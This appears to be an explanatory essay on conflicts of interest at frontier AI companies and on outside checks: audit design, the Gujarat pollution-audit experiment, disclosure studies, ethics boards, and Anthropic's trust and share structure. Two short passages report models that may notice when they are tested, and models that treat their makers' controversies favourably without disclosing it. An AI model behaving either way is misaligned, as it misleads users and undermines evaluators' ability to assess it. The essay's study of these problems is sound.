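# Independent oversight boards and multi-stakeholder engagement as checks on conflicts of interest in AI development

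## Conflicts of interest in AI companies and what outside oversight is meant to change

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Each largely decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release, and each makes money by releasing models. Independent oversight gives part of that decision, or at least part of the checking behind it, to people outside the company's management. These overseers sit on trusts, review boards, advisory panels and audit teams, and their powers range from replacing a company's directors to only writing a letter.

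According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. The company also has a financial reason to release models. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a draft in which it traced its revenue to new models and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

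### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition comes from medicine, where drug companies pay some of the doctors who prescribe and study their drugs. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describe a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk: a secondary interest may unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the person is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest can be money, but also promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. (The idea is older than this vocabulary. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, points out that law and public policy had long had an agreed meaning for it.)

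Under this definition, the situation itself is the conflict, whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. Most secondary interests are not wrong in themselves. A company has to earn money, and that becomes a problem only when earning it outweighs the company's duty.

The National Academies argue that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that trying to would be slow and intrusive. People accused of a conflict of interest therefore can't settle the matter by saying, as they tend to, that they would never let money influence them. Nor is it enough for them to ask that others judge their decisions and leave their finances alone, because most people affected by a decision can't assess it, and experts may be able to only after the damage is done.

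OpenAI's delay in going public shows how little outsiders can tell about a company's motives. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reported in September that Altman, the company's chief executive, had put off the listing and given safety work as the reason. OpenAI's finance chief had already flagged financial risks in April that might rule out a 2026 listing, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Altman may have delayed the listing for safety, for financial reasons, or both, but outsiders cannot tell which.

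Medicine distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two duties conflict and neither clearly takes priority. Decisions about releasing AI involve both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who weighs earlier cures against the chance of a catastrophe is weighing two duties. But early release also brings in revenue, so a sincere argument for it can be identical to a self-serving one.

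### The company's conflict, the personal conflict and the overseer's

The company's own conflict comes from revenue, rivalry and the need to raise money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it structural because the same firm pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its systems are too risky to release. They describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to test less, or to sign off early to meet a launch date. Safety work also competes for resources. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, and Wang and Soni add that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Someone inside the company has to choose that share, and the figure alone does not show whether it is too small.

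Competition makes it harder for AI companies to exercise restraint. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, and accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but asks why the company that is currently winning the race and preparing a share sale should help set the pace. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay appeared. This can be read as hypocrisy, or as evidence for Amodei's claim that no company can realistically slow down alone. Both readings are reasons to give outsiders a share in the decision.

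A serious counterargument is that companies can profit from being safe. Anthropic told investors that the market will reward trustworthy systems, and a bad accident would certainly hurt its brand. But customers cannot easily tell how safe a system is. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, where a careless developer makes the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, so the market rewards claims of safety whether or not they are true.

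A company's interests can even affect how its product behaves. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how AI models discuss news stories that embarrass AI companies, and found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treat their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Claude disclosed its conflict of interest in only a small fraction of samples. This kind of bias can arise without anyone ordering it or being aware of it, which is another reason to define a conflict of interest by the situation rather than by anyone's intent.

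Personal conflicts arise when decision-makers have interests of their own, most commonly equity. Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* explains that public companies usually pay executives in shares and bar them from large outside stakes, so that executives gain when the company gains. This removes a conflict between executives and shareholders but does not protect the public, because an executive who holds shares personally bears the financial cost of a delayed release.

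Sam Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but a court document showed that he held stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with it, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest stake, worth $1.7 billion, was in the fusion company Helion, where he also sat on the board until March 2026. Altman testified that he was recused "on both sides" when Helion agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy. He later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at more than six times its previous valuation. Business Today notes that he again took no part in the formal decision. Recusal prevents an executive from voting on such a proposal, but the employees who review it still know who made it.

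Directors' other posts can also divide their loyalties. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms commonly insist on board seats at the startups they invest in. A director appointed this way also answers to a fund that seeks a profit on its investment.

Overseers have conflicts of interest too, and can come to serve the organisations they oversee, which is usually called capture. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) points out that outside organisations that rely on testing AI models for income have a reason to produce favourable assessments, because they need AI companies to keep hiring them. Research on other kinds of auditor supports this concern. Ownership can create a similar conflict. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and can halt its releases. It also held about $167 billion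 in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), so a halt that lowered the company's value would shrink the foundation's own endowment.

### An invented release decision

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has finished a model but is unsure whether it is safe. Waiting long enough to find out would cost the company $200 million. Releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. If the accident happens, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the company $5 billion, or 5% of the harm, and other people will bear the rest.

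The company's expected loss from releasing is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Waiting costs $200 million, so the company releases, and no one there has been careless or made an arithmetic error in deciding this. The expected loss to everyone together is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is five times the cost of waiting.

Left to itself, the company will wait only if the chance of an accident is above 4%, because 4% of $5 billion is $200 million. When everyone's losses are counted, waiting is worthwhile from 0.2% upwards. If the chance is between 0.2% and 4%, waiting is therefore better for the public but not for the company.

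| Chance of the accident | Company's expected loss | Total expected loss | Company prefers to | Counting everyone, better to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $100 million | release | release |
| 1% | $50 million | $1 billion | release | wait |
| 5% | $250 million | $5 billion | wait | wait |

This simplified example assumes that waiting removes the danger and that the only loss from waiting is the $200 million. In reality, users would also go without the model for a while, which makes society's loss from delay larger than the company's. But some of the company's lost sales would go to rivals, and those sales are not a loss to society.

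The 5% share also needs defending. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so a very rich developer could in principle pay for $100 billion of harm. It would pay only if courts traced the harm to it, which is hard when the harm is spread over millions of people or a criminal did the immediate damage. Insurance might close the gap, since an insurer would charge for the risk before release. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

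An overseer changes this decision only if it counts the whole $100 billion loss, rather than just the company's $5 billion, and makes its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the company's team puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. A public-spirited overseer that accepts the team's estimate will calculate a total expected loss of $100 million, which is less than $200 million, and approve the release. An overseer that does its own tests and arrives at the correct 1%, but has a duty only to the company's shareholders, will also approve it, because it counts only the company's $5 billion.

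The estimate is the harder of the two to provide, by a wide margin. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice when it is testing them, and calls this a significant limit on its ability to assess their safety. An outsider faces the same limit and may well get the estimate wrong, but one with no stake in the launch has no particular reason to err in favor of release.

### Why outsiders cannot simply check

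Anyone who wants to estimate that 1% independently must get most of the evidence from the company. Customers and researchers can test a released model, but only after the company has made its decision. Brundage and colleagues find that published information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They expect this shortage of information to get worse, because companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and have good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker.

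Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States examined some models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. But developers usually grant such access through private contracts, and they have considerable influence over when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published afterwards.

Transparency can mean openness to overseers, who can see test results, internal messages or the model itself, or openness to the public, who can see what the company did and what the overseers concluded. Either can exist without the other. An auditor may have full access but publish no findings, and a company can publish hundreds of pages without letting anyone verify them. After the 2023 dispute over Altman's leadership, OpenAI's new board tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up an audit committee. Its directors may know that the rules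 work, but outsiders can't check because the company never made the details public.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. This is reasonable, since some of the material is dangerous and some is a legitimate trade secret. However, conflict-of-interest rules exist both to keep judgement sound and to give people grounds for trusting it, and a report the public cannot read serves the first purpose much better than the second.

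### Six arrangements and four questions

Companies, governments and campaigners have tried six main ways of bringing outsiders in.

- Trusts and nonprofit parents hold control rights, which are legal powers such as electing directors or stopping a release.
- Oversight boards are standing outside bodies that review a company's decisions and publish rulings or recommendations, as Meta's does for posts on Facebook and Instagram.
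- Advisory boards give a company advice that it is free to ignore.
- Third-party evaluators and auditors test models or examine safety practices, and Altman has promised some of them access close to an employee's, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.
- Public consultations collect the views of ordinary people on a decision that someone else will take.
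- Multi-stakeholder processes bring companies, civil society, academics and often governments together to write rules or review conduct.

An oversight body's label is a limited guide to its influence, because a trust can lack effective power and a panel with no formal power can still embarrass a company into changing course. Four questions give a better idea of what a given body can do.

It matters who chooses, pays and removes the overseers, because an overseer who needs the company's goodwill may start to judge trade-offs as the company does. Overseers also need enough access to information to form their own estimates instead of relying on the company's. Many agreements let the company redact passages before a report is published, so it matters whether the company can remove only trade secrets or also unfavorable findings.

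The effect of oversight also depends on what the company must do in response. Suppose the overseer in the example weighs the considerations correctly, has an accurate estimate and sees all the evidence, but can only advise. The company still expects to be $150 million better off by releasing. An overseer with the power to block the release could prevent it anyway. Publishing the overseer's advice might also prevent it, if a public warning would drive away more than $150 million worth of business.

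## Who chooses, pays and removes the overseers

A factory or bank usually picks the outside firm that audits it, pays the firm's fee and can hire a different one the next year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. AI companies mostly work with outside evaluators through similar private contracts.

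### How an overseer comes to depend on a company

Dependence can begin when overseers are selected. A company appointing a review panel can pick, from a list of qualified experts, the ones it finds constructive, who will tend to be those who already share its view of the risks. The panel will then lean towards the company even if every member says exactly what they think. Auditors' reputations have the same effect in a market for audits. Duflo and colleagues explain that an auditor known for leniency gets more work, and that one who has agreed the result beforehand can skip the measurements and charge less than an honest competitor.

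Once appointed, the overseer has a contract or a seat to lose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that many AI assessors are small, which makes them more vulnerable. Some assessors may have worked for an AI company and still hold shares in it that they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at one. This can matter even if the company threatens nobody. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

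Over the years an overseer also gets to know a company's staff, learns their constraints and picks up their sense of which worries are serious. Some of this knowledge is useful, but the familiarity can also bias the overseer. Cain notes in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, that most people imagine a conflicted expert as someone who knowingly lies for money, although the bias is more often unconscious.

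The best-known failure comes from financial auditing. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose the errors. Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and by 2000 many accounting firms made more from consulting than from auditing. Stock analysts also had a conflict of interest, because their banks wanted business from the companies they rated. Cain reports that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Scandals like this suggest that dependence corrupts judgement, but incompetence could also explain them. Separating the two explanations requires changing who pays the auditor while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

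### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo and colleagues came close to this in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, but hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

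The researchers worked with the regulator and took in all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, which they picked at random, they introduced a new system for 2009 and 2010:

1. They drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
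3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

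Near the end, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system, in which the client paid the auditor. For particulate matter in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors even reported readings in this range for some very clean plants, probably because writing down a passing number costs less than measuring.

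Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had placed it than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the difference. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

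The plants changed too, though by less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by under three percentage points, which could easily be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

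The plants that polluted most made most of the reductions, because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant's pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. Truthful reports changed what a plant did if its managers expected someone to act on them.

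The experiment cannot separate the effects of the package's parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one no matter who pays, and auditors who are paid more but not back-checked can take the money without changing how they audit. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, and call both figures tentative. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over time.

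### What carries over to AI

Assignment and central payment require only that someone other than the developer picks the evaluator and pays the fee, so they don't depend on an agreed measure of AI risk. In Gujarat, the researchers got far more honest reports from existing auditors, including firms that worked under both systems. This is encouraging for AI, because few people can test the most advanced models, and it would be hard to find new evaluators with no history in the industry.

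Back-checks are much harder to copy in AI. Particulate matter has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings. Many AI risks have no agreed unit, let alone a limit. A second evaluator could rerun the first one's test on the same version of a model and catch a misreported score. But if the test is a poor measure of the danger, or the model detects the test and behaves differently, both evaluators will get the same wrong answer. A bonus for accuracy could even do harm in such a new field, because in practice it would pay evaluators for agreeing with the checker, and an evaluator who found something new would lose money.

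AI evaluation also differs in scale. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, so a lottery could break up cosy relationships. A lottery among a handful of developers and a few capable evaluators would soon pair the same people again. Evaluators also need more than a day to understand a model and its safeguards. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about each client, as in financial auditing. The Gujarat regulator could also threaten to cut off a plant's electricity, while most AI evaluators have no equivalent power.

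### Whether disclosing a conflict is enough

A much easier remedy is to keep the payments and disclose them to readers. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, however much the policies otherwise differ. An AI evaluator could state at the top of each report that the developer had paid for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether such a notice protects the person who reads it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They assigned 147 students to be either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $27, for about ten seconds each from about three feet away, then guessed their values. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew the range of possible values, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

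The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, so that both wanted the same thing. The other two groups earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to a maximum. In one of these groups, a notice in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. All advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, which let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they recommended. Cain's dissertation gives the averages:

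| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
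| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who saw the notice discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their errors were larger than those of estimators who had no warning. The evidence is statistically solid for the increases in exaggeration and error, borderline for the fall in estimators' pay (p = 0.052), and weaker still for the rise in advisers' pay.

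The design was flawed because nearly everyone undervalued the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the true value. This is why estimators with a secretly conflicted adviser did no worse than those with an honest one. Cain reran the analysis with the honest advisers' private estimates in place of the true values, and the errors became $3.41, $4.52 and $6.20, in the order of the table's columns, with disclosure still producing the largest error.

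Advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration acceptable. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Cain's dissertation also describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and so had a reputation to protect. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an honest incentive suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

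Later experiments do not all agree. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin task online and again found larger errors with disclosure ($6.49) than without it ($4.85). But Robertson tested only the estimators, and gave them the average advice from the original study, so the result confirms that people discount biased advice too little without adding evidence that disclosure makes advisers more biased. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* casts doubt on that second effect, because its advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosure, nor did they expect disclosure to change the reader's reaction much. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers whose reputations were at stake. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

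Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure worked well often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an obvious interest in defending the original result, but the argument fits AI evaluation well. A biased evaluator funded by a developer will seldom lie deliberately, and most readers of a safety report know about as much as an estimator who saw the jar for ten seconds.

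On balance, disclosure does not reliably protect readers, and whether it worsens the advice remains open. Robertson found that it helped in one setting, when an unbiased adviser was also available. A notice that the developer paid for a safety report is therefore most useful when readers also have a report that the developer did not pay for.

### Five choices in designing a board

Much of this applies to boards as well as auditors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that creates an ethics board. It defines an ethics board as any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which includes both boards that only advise and boards whose rulings bind the company.

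The company has to decide what the board is responsible for. The board might advise the directors, review model releases, help assess risks, examine how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. A board made up of employees gets information easily, but managers can dissolve it. A separate legal entity with a contract is safer and can make binding decisions, although a company that ignores them faces, at worst, legal liability for breach of contract. Even procedural rules can cripple a board. If only the company can call a special meeting, for example, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company does not want to discuss.

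The two remaining choices, members and resources, have the most effect on whether the board stays independent. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee should often appoint the first members, since the task takes time and expertise. They would then let the board choose its own new members, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. But a board that picks its own successors may become insular, and outsiders would have no way to correct it. The paper suggests that a central organisation might oversee several companies' boards, but otherwise leaves this problem open.

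As an example of terms of office, they cite Meta's Oversight Board, whose members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Renewal deserves more suspicion than they give it. A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, and towards the end of a term is in much the same position as an auditor hoping for next year's contract. A single longer term would avoid this problem, but a disappointing member would stay longer.

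In their view, removing a board member should require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and no member should ever be removed for a decision they have made. For this to work, someone other than the company must judge whether the reason is genuine.

Board budgets can range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars a year. A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as Meta's practice of paying several years' money into a trust in advance. Members' own pay can also give the company leverage. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, and few established experts would compromise their judgement to keep that. A full-time salary is harder to give up. But members who earn their living elsewhere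 have less time to learn how the company works, which is a bigger problem when the risks are more complex. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to agree to a strong external board, because it would reduce their power.

### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable endowment | Fear of losing the budget | Ties up a large sum, even if the overseer proves poor |
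| Staggered terms, removal only for cause | Fear of losing the seat | Protects weak members as well |
| Assignment by a third party | Selection of agreeable overseers | Loses familiarity with the company |
| Pooled industry fund | Reliance on one client | Contributors share many interests |
| Public funding | Reliance on the industry | Exposes overseers to political pressure |
| An overseer of auditors | Tolerance of careless or dishonest work | Leaves the company choosing and paying |

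An endowment gives the overseer money that the company cannot take back. A body that spends $20 million a year and draws 4% of its capital annually needs an endowment of $500 million. Funding for a few years at a time is easier to obtain, but the overseer becomes dependent on the company again as the money runs low. An endowment of the company's own shares, however, gives the overseer a financial interest in the share price, as with the OpenAI Foundation.

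Staggered terms end in different years. If nine members served three-year terms and three seats came up each year, a company that controlled appointments would need two rounds to replace a majority. That would give the remaining members time to object in public, but the company could still replace the majority if it was willing to wait.

The lottery in Gujarat is one way for a third party to assign evaluators. If AI evaluators were assigned this way, a developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to people it had not chosen, so the body running the scheme would have to vet the evaluators for security. That body would also become an obvious target for lobbying.

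Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. Industries have organised their own inspections before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the inspection association that grew into the first TÜV, the German system that now certifies cars and medical devices.

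Paying overseers from a pooled fund removes their fear of losing a single client. It does less to counter interests that all the contributors share, such as keeping tests short or leaving a whole category of risk out of scope. The fund would also have few contributors, and each could threaten to leave if payment were voluntary. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would require a law.

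Public funding would end evaluators' financial dependence on the industry but make them dependent on a government, which may want its own country's AI companies to win or may buy from them. Public salaries would also have to compete with those at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues do not consider state funding plausible for ethics boards, though governments already pay for some model testing.

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of US public companies under the supervision of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but the Act did not include it. Companies also went on paying the firms that audited them. Supervision can make careless work riskier for an auditor,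 but the auditor still has a reason to keep the client happy. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any country that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

A supervisor also needs standards to judge the work against, which accounting has had for decades. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord of September 2026 asks AI developers for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter requirements, so Desai's recommendations warrant more caution than the criticism of the accord.

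Some bodies already restrict financial ties to AI developers. Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, refuses payment from the developers it assesses. Excluding anyone with ties to the industry would go much further and would shut out many of the people who know how AI models are built. Schuett and colleagues describe the relevant expertise as scarce.

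In Robertson's coin experiment, people with no adviser erred by $11.65 on average, compared with $6.49 for those whose only adviser had a disclosed conflict. Guessing coins is very different from assessing an AI model, but an overseer who knows too little may likewise do worse than a knowledgeable one with a bias. Narrower rules would keep more of the expertise. For instance, former employees could sell their shares before they assess a company, or wait some years before evaluating their old employer and assess its competitors in the meantime.

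## Trusts, nonprofit parents and safety committees that hold power over the company

An overseer with control rights can stop a release or replace directors who ignore a problem, whereas an auditor can only report the problem, and the company may ignore the report. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit parent appoints the whole board, and one of the nonprofit's committees can halt a model's release.

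Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors can accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they decide how to strike the balance. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A lot therefore depends on who can appoint and remove the directors.

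### Anthropic's trust and its share

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have a reason to weigh the public's interests when its decisions would have effects far beyond the company. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no equity in Anthropic and draw no salary from it, according to R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026).

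*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who may later work for the company has a conflict of interest under the medical definition, and a ban on holding shares does not remove it. Cuéllar's move does not show that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee.

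The trust's power comes from a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
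| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. But thezvi, who went through the filing in detail, calls one of the trust's four seats "trickier" than the rest. According to the front page of the prospectus, the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorized board. That wording means the trust may not be free to fill all four Class T seats as it likes. If one of them needs someone else's consent, the trust controls only three seats outright, one short of a majority.

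The word "authorized" also matters because it counts all seats, including empty ones. The trust's directors became a majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The others were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not name the fourth director at the time, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) identifies Liddell by process of elimination. The trust had waited almost three years for its majority and lost it within weeks, when Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7.

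Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the same six directors, and no seventh, in the insiders' shareholdings it took from the prospectus before the November listing. Anthropic therefore seems to have gone public with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The trust could still fill a fourth seat and had months to do so. Finding a qualified director without a competing business takes time, and Kreps may have left because of such a conflict, but the delay meant that the trust's directors apparently lacked a majority when the company listed.

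The trustees are financially disinterested, but the directors they elect hold shares and would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. Narasimhan held 176,050 shares at the listing, worth at least $14 million based on NPR's valuation of each founder's roughly 240 million shares at more than $20 billion. Hastings and Liddell each held 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more.

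### The founders' vote and the way to end the trust

The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that the seven founders decide by majority how to use it, with one vote each. Four founders can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' personal shares add about another 11% of the total vote.

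This protects Anthropic from outside investors. A fund that objected to a costly delay could buy every available Class A share and still lose. The founders' privilege lapses once most of them have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover attempt. The trust would then have the most influence in board elections.

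The founders and the trust can check each other, but only the founders have a way to abolish the other side. That way has changed since 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew over time, as the technology became more powerful. The trust's designers called this a failsafe that protected stockholders, and regarded the arrangement as a modest experiment.

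By the time of the listing, dissolving the trust required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Outside investors can no longer dissolve it if even one founder objects. This better protects the trust from investors but makes it more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to oversee.

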